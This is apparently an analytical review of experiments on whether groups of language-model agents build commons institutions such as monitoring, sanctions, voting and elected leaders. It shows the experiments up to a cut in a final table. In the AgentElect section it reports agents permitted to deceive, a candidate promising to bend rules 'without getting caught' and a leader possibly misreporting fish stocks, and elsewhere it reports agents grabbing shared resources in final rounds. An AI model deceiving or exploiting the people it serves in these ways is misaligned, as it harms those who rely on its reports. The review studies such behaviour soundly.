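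Tuoti wanted to know whether the herders would spontaneously develop mutual monitoring, graduated sanctions and gradual revision of their rules. Preliminary experiments used three fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They produced four recurring patterns of collapse, which Tuoti names without defining:

- "Defection Cascade" presumably means that one herder's expansion prompts the others to expand too.
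- "Overshoot-Panic" suggests that herders add too many cows and then react too late or too violently.
- "Cooperative Paralysis" may describe herders who stay on good terms while nobody removes enough cows.
- "Hybrid Architecture Failure" is the most obscure, and could refer to a breakdown between herders that run on different kinds of system.

The length of the herders' memory, their ability to send messages, and how developers had trained the model to behave all affected when a collapse began. Tuoti does not specify whether longer memories or more messages delayed or hastened collapse. Either is plausible, since a herder who remembers a neighbour's broken promise may become more careful or may retaliate.

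Tuoti reports none of the three institutions, but also does not report how many runs collapsed or how often herders tried to set up an institution. The design is a fair test of rule revision, because herders can propose and amend rules in their messages. It is a weaker test of the other two. Herders have less need to monitor their neighbours, because the prompt already describes what the neighbours are doing. They also have no more power to sanction anyone than the fishers in GovSim do, because each herder controls only its own herd.

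### Why an agreement can hold without an institution

Economists call this sort of conversation cheap talk. It binds nobody and does not directly change the payoffs. Game theorists have long known that such messages can still be informative when the speakers' interests are sufficiently aligned, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the theory.

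In the fishery, the agents' interests are often aligned. Suppose four agents take ten tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes everything else. The fifth gets 60 tons that month and nothing afterwards, but ten tons a month for a year would have brought it 120. An agent that cares about long-run income therefore does better to restrain itself if it expects the others to keep to ten tons. Talking helps it form that expectation, so the group doesn't need threats to restrain it.

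This reasoning protects the lake against large-scale greed but not against small breaches. If the fifth agent takes 12 tons a month while the others keep to ten, the stock falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, and the agents empty the lake in the fifth month. The other four can prevent this by cutting their combined catch by two tons a month. Over the year, the cheat then catches 144 tons, while the others average 114. Unless they can make the cheat stop, they must either lose the fishery or keep catching less to make up for its excess.

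Agents can also stop showing restraint in the last round. In another of Borah's games, one agent, the king, moved last and could take as much as it liked. GPT-5 groups survived every run when all agents were equal, but all collapsed when there was a king, after about four rounds on average. Borah shows two runs with a king that reached the end, one with GPT-4o and one with o3. In both, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The king's prompt included the number of rounds remaining, so it could have been holding back early to protect its own future income.

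### How to find an institution in a transcript

A coder can identify an institution in a transcript only by following a rule over several months. Piatti and colleagues coded one utterance at a time, which can identify a proposal for a limit but not whether anyone remembered, used or defended it. A coder could look for signs that agents know a rule and expect others to enforce it, as in Ostrom's account of working rules.

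| Event | An agreed limit only | An institution |
|---|---|---|
| An agent decides its catch | It may work out a safe amount afresh | It refers to the group's rule |
| Someone exceeds the limit | Others complain or change their own catches | Someone applies a consequence that the group had accepted |
| The stock falls | Agents keep the old limit or adjust separately | The group revises the limit by a method it has used or agreed before |
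| A newcomer arrives | He infers the norm from others' catches | Members tell him the rule and what happens if he breaks it |

The first row is practical to code because GovSim's web interface lets researchers click on a catch and read the prompt and the model's reply. If an agent reaches its ten-ton catch by dividing half of 100 tons by five, it would probably have taken the same amount without any agreement. If it cites a promise to the group in its reasoning, the agreement may have mattered. A model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its choice, so a researcher should also delete the agreement from some agents' memories and see whether their catches change.

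The case of Luke, a newcomer, shows why coders need an intermediate category. John noticed Luke's large catch, appealed to an agreement to work together and asked for a change. This rebuke invoked a shared norm and could count as the mildest step in a system of graduated sanctions, since Castellón's small fines also worked partly through embarrassment. But John mentioned no consequence if Luke did it again, and Luke's proposed meeting was only a suggestion. A coder should record a norm and a rebuke, and graduated sanctions only if a second offence brought a harsher response that the others recognised as following from the rule.

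An experimenter could make second offences common enough to study by adding an agent that takes 12 tons every month whatever the others say, and by hiding the mayor's reports in half of the runs. The other agents would have to discover the excess, decide how to respond, and learn that talking to this fisher does not work.

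## Groups offered monitoring and punishment

GovSim's fishers could scold Luke for overfishing but could not penalize him. Other experimenters have given language-model agents the power to punish, mostly in public-good games, where players contribute to a common fund. Everyone gets a fresh allowance each round, so a bad round does no lasting damage. These experiments therefore test whether agents will pay to enforce a norm and whether others then obey it, but not how agents look after a resource that can collapse.

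### What it costs to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, offered costly punishment to groups of seven agents. Suppose all seven have joined a group that allows it. Each receives 20 tokens and can put some of them into a common project. The program multiplies the total contributed by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to each of the seven. Contributing therefore increases the group's combined tokens but leaves the contributor with fewer than if they had kept theirs.

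Each agent then gets 20 more tokens, which it can keep or spend on punishing or rewarding the others. Each token spent on punishment removes 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward adds 1. The table shows what each agent has at the end of the round.

| What happens in the round | Free rider | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 tokens | none | 52 each |
| One contributes nothing and nobody punishes | 67.4 | 47.4 each |
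| The other six each spend one token on punishment | 49.4 | 46.4 each |
| One member spends six tokens on punishment alone | 49.4 | 41.4 for the punisher, 47.4 for the other five |
| Nobody contributes or punishes | 40 | none |

The free rider gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. Five punishment tokens remove only 15, so the group needs to spend six to make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider then starts to contribute, every other member earns 4.6 tokens more in each later round, and a lone punisher would recover its six tokens within two rounds. But the other five members would gain just as much per round without paying, so each does best if somebody else punishes, and the free rider goes unpunished if they all wait.

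Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Ostrom counted this enforcement dilemma as the third level because she put rule-making second. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that a player who always cooperates is still a second-order free rider if it never gives up some of its own payoff to punish those who don't.

Törbel got around this problem by letting the official who caught a farmer with too many cows keep half the fine. Under that rule, the lone punisher in the table would spend 6 tokens and receive 9, half of the 18 it took from the free rider, for a net gain of 3. It would also have a motive to fine the innocent. In the seven-agent game the tokens vanish, so a punisher gains only if behaviour improves later.

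### Seven agents and two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on the 2006 experiment in which people gradually moved to a group with sanctions. In each of fifteen rounds, every agent chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's project. The agents couldn't talk to one another. They ran on four general-purpose models and several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

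The instructions described the payoffs but set no goal. Most models played five runs, though o1-preview and o3-mini-high played only one each because of the expense.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
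| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama agents contributed about as much as people did but reached that level differently. They chose the sanctioning group in all but two of their 525 decisions, whereas many people first tried the group without sanctions. The agents also gave about sixteen rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

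Rewards are a weak form of enforcement in this game. A reward moves one token from one member to another, so members who all reward each other equally end up where they started. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, an average contribution of 12.6 tokens would give each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. The o3-mini agents on the high setting averaged 37, so they must have lost more than ten tokens each per round to punishment. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

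The reasoning models failed in different ways. Agents running on o1-mini abandoned the sanctioning group and their contributions collapsed. They contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of decisions, which agents running on the general-purpose models never did. One o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents running on o3-mini at the low and medium settings kept contributing around ten tokens whatever happened, even though those on the medium setting always joined the sanctioning group. Agents running on o1-preview and o3-mini-high swung between cooperation and free-riding.

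It is unclear whether the sanctions did much to raise contributions. Llama agents still contributed 18.8 on average when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made a punishment token remove only 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when the researchers tripled the cost of punishing. These were single runs, but they suggest that the Llama agents would have contributed heavily anyway. The experiment also had no version in which every group lacked sanctions, so it cannot show how much the option to punish added.

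The instructions may have affected who joined. Judging by the recorded earnings, agents outside the sanctioning group also received the additional 20 tokens. But when the experimenters reworded the game as a community project, the instructions mentioned those tokens only for members, so an agent could reasonably have joined to get them. Even so, o1-mini joined about as rarely as before.

### Whether reasoning is to blame

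*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also links reasoning to weaker enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested only groups, but this paper includes games in which the victim of unfair treatment can punish and others in which a bystander can. Reasoning models cooperated less and punished less.

The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models may already be out of date. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where private gain conflicts with the common good. When the agents played only once, all the newer models almost always chose the selfish action, with or without reasoning. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

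Their instructions also told each agent to maximise its own points, unlike those in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Such differences greatly affected GPT-4o's behaviour. It never free-rode in the seven-agent game, but did so about 80% of the time in the one-round public-good game, which had no sanctions.

### Two comparisons with human data

In a well-known human experiment, four people play ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Without punishment, contributions start at around half the allowance and fall to 3.0 tokens by the final round, compared with 15.2 tokens with punishment.

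Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to ten points to each of the other three agents. Each point cost the sender 1 token and took 3 from the recipient. To test whether the word "punishment" itself discouraged agents from using the sanction, Teo offered the same sanction under four different names. The table gives average contributions in the last round.

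| Model size (billions of parameters) | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

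In the main comparison, which called the sanction a "deduction", contributions fell slightly at every model size. The sanction didn't raise contributions under other names either, except for a rise of half a token when the 7-billion-parameter model could charge a "fee". Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction depressed cooperation, not the connotations of its name. That may be too strong, because changing the name shifted the 14-billion-parameter model's contributions by almost five tokens, more than the "deduction" stage did at any size. However, no name was consistently better or worse than the others.

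Part of the problem was that, at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish high contributors too, often because a free rider is retaliating against someone who punished it. Among the agents, though, receiving punishment in one round barely predicted punishing others in the next. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, they targeted high contributors from the first round, before there was any punishment to retaliate against. Only the largest model tended to punish low contributors, and it gained nothing from doing so either. Teo treats the targeting results as provisional because they changed with model size and wording.

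The agents also seem to have learned little from round to round. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would give, it raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, close to the human range. But across the experiment contributions stayed flat or rose, while people's fell by almost a token a round. Teo thinks the model retrieves a fixed depth of strategic reasoning for a type of game and keeps to it. Ostrom thought small fines work by informing offenders, and an agent like that would gain little from the information.

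In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the same kind of game with a wider range of small, freely downloadable models. In the first round, eight of the eleven models contributed about as much as people do. By the last round, none did, because most had increased their contributions instead of reducing them.

Adding punishment lowered final contributions significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the allowance. In the typical model, at least one agent punished another in 97% of runs. The models that spent most on punishment were also those whose contributions fell furthest. Bin Tareaf infers that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. But the correlation would also appear if agents punished more because contributions were already falling, or if they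 punished the wrong members, as in Teo's study.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B agents never punished, and having the option didn't change their contributions. They had little reason to punish, since without the option Qwen3-8B agents contributed everything in the first and last rounds, and Qwen3-14B agents contributed exactly half. The lack of punishment is therefore weak evidence of how either model would treat a free rider.

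Punishment had less room to raise contributions in both studies than in the human experiment. People who end up giving 3 tokens out of 20 can give 12 more. Teo's 7-billion-parameter agents already gave 15.6, and four of Bin Tareaf's models gave at least 97% of their allowance without punishment. These high contributions explain why punishment could not help those groups as much as it helped people. They do not explain why contributions fell, or why Teo's largest model, which gave only 8 tokens, failed to improve.

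The lack of conversation doesn't explain the difference from people either, since the human players could not talk. The models' small size may explain it. Bin Tareaf warns against drawing conclusions about frontier models from these results. Small models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. For example, presenting the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence raised one model's contributions by 21 percentage points.

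### Where punishment seems to help

Some experiments have had better results. Dante, in *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt the 1992 common-pool experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. Of these studies, it is the closest to a commons because its players draw on a shared pool. Fines in the original experiment worked best after a group had discussed and chosen them, so small models that punish without communicating may be a poor guide to how agents would use fines after a discussion.

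*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) gives some support to that idea. In its public-good game, cooperation improved when agents could talk before each round. In another experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce a human pattern in which bystanders who pay to punish selfishness appear trustworthy. Agents reproduced it only when the researchers gave them individual personalities and prompted them to consider what others were thinking, so the researchers supplied much of what made punishment worthwhile.

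Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, found that explicit punishment helped establish cooperation in a diner's dilemma, a game in which diners splitting the bill are tempted to order expensive dishes.

The effect of punishment also depends on how much a group punishes. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a game by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which twelve agents give resources to one another over twelve rounds. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better when they had the option to punish. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. An average over models would hide these opposite effects.

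### Punishing those who punish

One possible answer to the second-order problem is to punish members who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this a metanorm in 1986. It gives everyone a reason to enforce the original norm, though someone must then take on the burden of enforcing the metanorm.

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami looked for metanorms among seven GPT-4 agents in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024). Each agent could take a test honestly for about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. The program announced who had cheated. The agents then held a discussion, in which any of them could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The experimenters told the agents how bold and how vengeful to be, on a scale up to seven.

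Agents punished most when the prompts made them both bold and vengeful. In two of ten such runs, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished for disturbing the order. In two others, a cheat retaliated on behalf of another cheat. Attacks on punishers make the norm harder to enforce. Horiguchi and colleagues present these attacks as a kind of metanorm, and write in their abstract of agents punishing those who do not punish, but the behavior they describe is close to the reverse.

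In a longer experiment, successful agents passed on their traits for 40 generations. Punishment first increased and then settled, and boldness and vengefulness stayed around middling levels. When agents instead inherited short written personalities, some populations got rid of cheats quickly and another cheated a great deal. The starting personalities affected the outcome, so even this old model did not have one fixed tendency to punish.

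### Enforcement that nobody pays for

Groups can also try to do without costly punishers. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using the same models and games in which agents had behaved selfishly when they played only once. They scored outcomes from 0% (everybody is selfish) to 100% (everybody cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game with no help | 7% |
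| New partner each round, with a full record of past dealings | 23% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's own actions | 32% |
| Same partners for several rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

Agents that keep the same partners can punish them by refusing to cooperate in later rounds, but the punishers also lose the benefits of cooperation. With a mediator or contract, the agents propose terms and vote on them, and the program then carries them out. No agent has to give up anything to enforce the terms. The high scores therefore depend on ready-made enforcement, which villages had to organise and pay for themselves.

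In theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation if they had a mediator, a contract, lasting partners, or a full record of past dealings. Lasting partners and full records suffice only if the chance of further rounds is high enough. The proof relies on the threat that once one player stops cooperating, everyone will switch to selfish play. Selfish play throughout is also consistent with the theory, so the theory cannot be used to predict which outcome a group will reach.

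The records of past dealings are most relevant to second-order free riders. A full record shows whom a partner refused to help, so a player can in principle tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. Yet agents didn't use the full record to reward good enforcers, and scores were no better with it than with the simpler one. Agents were also less willing to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all.

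### Who watches, and whether penalties rise

The games with punishment let agents sanction each other, but they do not properly test monitoring or graduated sanctions, Ostrom's fourth and fifth principles.

| Study | How agents learned what others had done | Whether penalties could rise with repeated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The program listed every contribution free | No, because it changed the agents' labels each round |
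| Teo | The program listed every contribution free | Hardly, because punishers saw only the current round |
| Bin Tareaf | The program supplied a free history | Probably, since agents had fixed names and a memory of five rounds |
| Horiguchi and colleagues | The program announced cheating free | No, because each punishment took a fixed 90 points |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games | The program supplied a free history of three rounds | Only by withholding cooperation for longer |

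The experimenter imposed the monitoring in all five designs, and agents never had to pay for it, appoint a guard or check whether a guard was honest. An experimenter could hide the contributions in the seven-agent game and charge one token to inspect one member. An agent that inspected all six others would spend six tokens before punishing anybody, and the punishment needed to make free-riding unprofitable would cost another six. Agents might then share the inspections, take turns, or pay one member to do them all.

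Several designs let agents choose a heavier penalty for a worse offence, which meets part of Ostrom's definition of graduated penalties. None of the studies here compares graduated penalties with flat ones. A useful comparison would give agents lasting names and a record of past offences. The program would set the penalties at first, so that every offender faced a known schedule.

In the seven-agent game, an experiment would need three penalty schedules to tell whether agents only compare payoffs or respond to penalties as Ostrom's account predicts. Free-riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens. An agent that only compares payoffs will free-ride every time if the penalty is always 3 tokens, never if it is always 18, and twice if it rises from 3 to 9 and then 18. Ostrom's account predicts that some offenders will stop after losing 3 tokens, even though free-riding again would still gain them tokens.

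The experiment would also need offenders who can change their behaviour. A scripted cheat can be used to study how others punish, but not whether the punishment works. Some offences should be accidental or arise from hardship, like a Castellón farmer's theft of water in a drought, because leniency has little advantage if every offender cheats deliberately. Once the effect of the schedule is clear, the experimenter could let agents choose the penalties and see whether that has any additional effect.

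Whether contributions are hidden also affects what an offender can learn from a small first fine. In a game that publishes every contribution, the offender already knows that others are watching, so the fine gives it no new information.

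## Groups that vote on a norm or elect a leader

Agents in most of the punishment games could choose whom to fine, but they had no procedure for agreeing on what counted as an offence. Researchers have tested Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, with groups that vote on the wording of a norm and groups that elect a leader. Another experiment gives one agent more power than the others, who have no say.

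### A village that votes on its fishing policy

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, drew on Ostrom's work to simulate a fishing village. Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. In each round, every villager chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches *αeR* fish, where *R* is the number of fish in the lake and *α* is a constant for fishing efficiency. A villager who keeps the same effort therefore catches less as the lake empties. In GovSim, an agent that asks for ten tons gets ten tons until the fish run short, so an outdated limit does more harm there.

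If the villagers leave *S* fish, the next round starts with *S* + *rS*(1 − *S*/300), where *r* is the growth rate. Growth is greatest when the lake is half full and zero when it is full. With 150 fish left, a "rich" lake (*r* = 0.6) gains 45 fish, so each villager can sustainably take 4.5 a round. A "harsh" lake (*r* = 0.2) gains 15, so each can take 1.5.

Every villager must also eat a fixed number of fish per round, and dies if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little or too much.

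The prompts contain neither formula. An agent sees how much effort the others put in and how much each has accumulated, and must infer from this how much fishing the lake can sustain. Gupta and colleagues hid the formulas because a model might otherwise repeat a solution from its training data.

After fishing, each agent may punish one other agent. It then updates its personal strategy and proposes a community policy in ordinary language. The agents then vote on the proposals. In the next round, the program shows everyone the exact words of the winning policy when they choose their effort and decide whom to punish. The agents cannot discuss the proposals, and no program checks whether anyone obeys the policy.

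In this design, the experimenters impose monitoring by having the program display everyone's effort for free. They offer punishment as an option, and the agents write the policy's content under a voting procedure that the experimenters fixed.

It is unclear whether punishers bore a cost. Gupta and colleagues say they did when describing the model, but list the cost as 0 in their table of parameters. If the language-model runs used that value, the second-order free-rider problem disappears. The table may contain mistakes, however, because its values make selfish agents in the rule-based version of the simulation more likely to punish than altruistic ones, and Gupta and colleagues describe the opposite in the accompanying text.

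### What the vote added

Gupta and colleagues tested what sustained the lake by switching off the vote, the imitation of successful villagers, or both. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in both lakes. The villagers started with selfish maxims ("Take as much as you can before others do"), altruistic ones, or a mixture. Each combination of model, lake and starting maxims was run ten times, giving 180 runs per arrangement of voting and imitation. Each run lasted at most 50 rounds.

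| What the villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote and imitation | about 23.0 (calculated) |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Gupta and colleagues do not report how long the groups with both channels survived, but their other figures allow an estimate. They compare both the imitation-only groups and the groups with neither channel against an average of 20.98 rounds. Each test has 898 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of runs, so it covers 900 runs. Of these, 180 come from the arrangement being tested, which leaves 720 on the other side of the comparison, the total for all four arrangements. If 20.98 is the average of all four, the groups with both channels must have survived about 23.0 rounds on average.

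Gupta and colleagues write that voting alone sometimes outperforms the full system, particularly in selfish societies, and support this with average survival times of 38.21 and 27.1 rounds. But both averages are labelled as coming from voting-only groups, so neither describes the full system. The test has 238 degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of 60 selfish voting-only runs with all 180 voting-only runs, including the same 60. The other 120 runs averaged about 21.5 rounds. The figures therefore show that among groups that could only vote, those with selfish maxims lasted longer than the others.

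The claim may still be right on average, since 27.1 is higher than 23.0, but the paper reports no test of that difference. Selfish groups may have done well because they were less likely to starve. In the main experiment, which covered seven models, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes died in the rich lake because they fished too little.

By these averages, the vote added about 11 rounds for villagers who could not imitate each other and about 5 for those who could. The vote's effect also depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups averaged 32.3.

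Rule-based agents automatically copy a successful neighbour's strategy, while language-model villagers read about their neighbours' efforts and earnings and draw their own conclusions. If switching off imitation meant hiding this information from the villagers, the longest-lived groups had a shared norm but little ability to monitor one another. That would be surprising to anyone who expects Ostrom's principles to reinforce each other among agents as they did in villages.

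None of the four arrangements isolates the effect of punishment. Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off in their rule-based simulation and the stock fell faster, but those agents punished and harvested by formulas the researchers had written.

The wording of the proposals suggests how the policy changed. In the rich lake, agents on both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o at first proposed that everyone fish with full effort, believing the lake could sustain it. By round 10, a DeepSeek-R1 agent was proposing to continue "the policy of reducing effort to 0.6". GPT-4o agents lowered their proposals more slowly, to 0.9 at round 10, 0.8 at round 20 and 0.6 at round 30. In these proposals, the agents referred to an existing policy and adjusted it, whereas the GovSim fishers only arrived at similar catches. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often villagers punished others, or whether those punished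 had exceeded the agreed effort.

### Choosing a leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentElect, a version of GovSim with elections. Groups of eight agents, or twenty in some runs, fish for up to six months. Each month, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling.

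In the elected groups, four agents are candidates. Each has an assigned "social value orientation", a psychological measure of how much a person cares about their own gains relative to other people's. An altruistic candidate gives up income for others, and a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, including itself. An individualistic candidate cares only about its own income, while a competitive one also wants the others to earn less. Some groups have one candidate of each type, and others lean towards one end of the scale. The voters have no assigned orientation.

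At the start of each month, every candidate writes an agenda with its principles, its quotas and its approach to enforcement. The voters read the agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All the agents then fish privately. Only the leader sees the true catches. It reports them to the group and then opens a discussion.

Faulkner and colleagues compared these elected groups with groups that kept one appointed leader throughout and with groups that had no leader. They ran 640 simulations using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt instructed agents to be honest in half of the simulations and allowed them to conceal or manipulate information in the other half.

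Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They caught 16.7% more fish than groups with appointed leaders and survived 35.5% longer.

These percentages are hard to reproduce from the eight tables of results, which cover each combination of model, group size and honesty setting. In a simple average over the tables, elected groups caught 43% more than leaderless ones and survived 58% longer. Averaging the eight percentage gains in survival instead gives 122%, close to the published figure, but that method heavily weights settings where leaderless groups collapsed immediately. In two of the eight tables, leaderless groups survived slightly longer than elected ones.

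### Elections or good characters?

The appointed leaders make it possible to separate the effect of an election from the effect of a cooperative leader. The figures below are simple averages over the eight tables.

| Who led the group | Total catch (tons) | Months survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 3.0 |
| Appointed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |
| Appointed individualistic leader | 141 | 2.6 |
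| Appointed altruistic leader | 170 | 5.3 |
| Appointed prosocial leader | 188 | 5.5 |
| Elected leaders | 172 | 4.7 |

Groups with a prosocial leader and no elections did better than groups that held elections. In the main GPT-4o table, they caught 221 tons and survived 5.8 months, compared with 179 tons and 4.5 months for groups with elections. They lasted longer in all eight tables and caught more in seven. Groups with a competitive leader usually emptied the lake in the first month, so simply having a leader did not help.

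Elections were useful mainly for avoiding the worst leaders. The four types of appointed leader together averaged 150 tons and 3.6 months, roughly what a group could expect if it had to keep a randomly chosen leader. Groups that elected their leader averaged 22 tons and one month more. Faulkner and colleagues likewise suggest that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

Even the comparison between elected groups and groups under an appointed prosocial leader is imperfect, because the groups had different members. An elected group contains four agents with assigned characters, and the candidates who lose continue to fish. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a month on average, while an equal share of the sustainable catch from a full lake would be about 6 tons. Groups under an appointed prosocial leader have no competitive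 candidate. Isolating the effect of voting would require groups with the same four candidates and a leader chosen by lottery.

Another explanation for the gain over leaderless groups is that leaders publish their agendas before the first harvest, and these often contain a number, such as 5 tons each. Leaderless agents have no such guide, because GovSim's fishers harvest before they talk. Leaderless groups of twenty agents running on GPT-4.1 emptied the lake in the first month of every run. A sensible quota posted before the first harvest might have saved some of these groups without a leader.

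Leaders on Gemini 2.5 Flash helped with the opposite problem, too little fishing. When told to be honest, leaderless Gemini groups survived 5.9 months on average but caught only 114 tons. Groups with elected leaders survived about as long and caught 213 tons. The leaders seem to have encouraged timid fishers to catch more.

Voters chose well in groups with one candidate of each type, where prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes and competitive ones often received none. But many candidates revealed their orientation in their agendas, even though the prompt told them to keep it secret. One individualistic candidate, which had permission to deceive, promised to look for ways to bend the rules "without getting caught". Voters noticed such remarks and cited them as reasons to vote for someone else. The test would have been much harder if the selfish candidates had concealed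 their selfishness.

### What an elected leader could do

Faulkner and colleagues relate their design to Ostrom's principles in general terms. They say leaders can propose rules in their agendas and the discussion allows participation and conflict resolution, which relates the design to her principles on collective choice and dispute resolution. They also say rivals can sanction a dishonest leader by exposing it, which relates the design more loosely to her principles on monitoring and sanctions.

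The claim about collective choice is the most convincing, partly because the agents could change a leader's proposal after the election. In one conversation, the altruistic leader Julia proposes a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who caught 20 tons the month before, objects to losing so much income and suggests 6. Several others agree with him. Julia offers 5 tons and then 5.5, which the group accepts. Jack had a large effect on the rule despite losing the election. Nobody suggests that he should take less to make up for his 20 tons.

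Many agendas include fines, reduced quotas or suspension from fishing for those who take too much, but the leaders had no way to impose these penalties. Agents could ignore a quota, and Faulkner and colleagues mention enforcement of group rules only as a possible extension. The only penalties were criticism and, for a leader, losing the next election, which did not reduce its catch. Agents could argue in the discussion, but nobody had the authority to settle disputes that the water court at Valencia has.

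The leader's report comes closer to Ostrom's fourth principle than any arrangement in the punishment games, because the leader is a fellow fisher who monitors everyone's catch and needs the other fishers' votes. The syndics of Valencia have a similar role among irrigators.

Elected groups were still vulnerable to dishonesty. When agents had permission to mislead, average survival fell from 5.3 months to 4.1 in elected groups and from 3.9 to 3.3 in groups with appointed leaders. The drop was larger in elected groups because a competitive appointed leader ruined the lake with or without this permission. All the agents received the permission, so the decline cannot be attributed to false reports alone.

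Lies are also difficult to tell from mistakes. In one run, agents asked for a total of 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The competitive leader listed every request correctly, then doubled the stock to 200 before subtracting the catch, and announced that 56 tons remained. Faulkner and colleagues treat this as an attempt to falsely reassure the group, but it could be bad arithmetic.

In one group with an appointed prosocial leader, the agents agreed to set up a working group that the experimenters had not asked for. Coordinated by Kate, it was to monitor how fast the fish were reproducing and recommend changes to the quota, but it would not monitor the fishers. Seven of the eight agents were to serve on it, so there was little division of labour. A voter's memory from the next month still records the plan, but the agents formed the working group after the fifth month of a six-month run,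 too late to show whether it would have any effect.

### Bosses and kings

Unlike voters in AgentElect, who could replace their leader every month, the subordinate agents in Borah's simulation, SovSim, could not replace theirs. SovSim adapts an experiment that Ostrom ran with the economists James Cox and James Walker, in which four people took money once from a shared $120. In some versions one of them moved last, either as a "boss" with the same limit as everyone else or as a "king" with no limit. According to Borah, human kings took much more when the money belonged to the group from the start than when the players had contributed it themselves.

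Borah extended the game to twelve rounds, with whatever was left doubling each time up to $120, and used four versions:

- With equal power, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each.
- With a boss, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- With a king, three peasants choose first, and the king can take everything that remains.
- With a lying king, the king first announces how much is in the pool. The announcement can be false, and the peasants know this.

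The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
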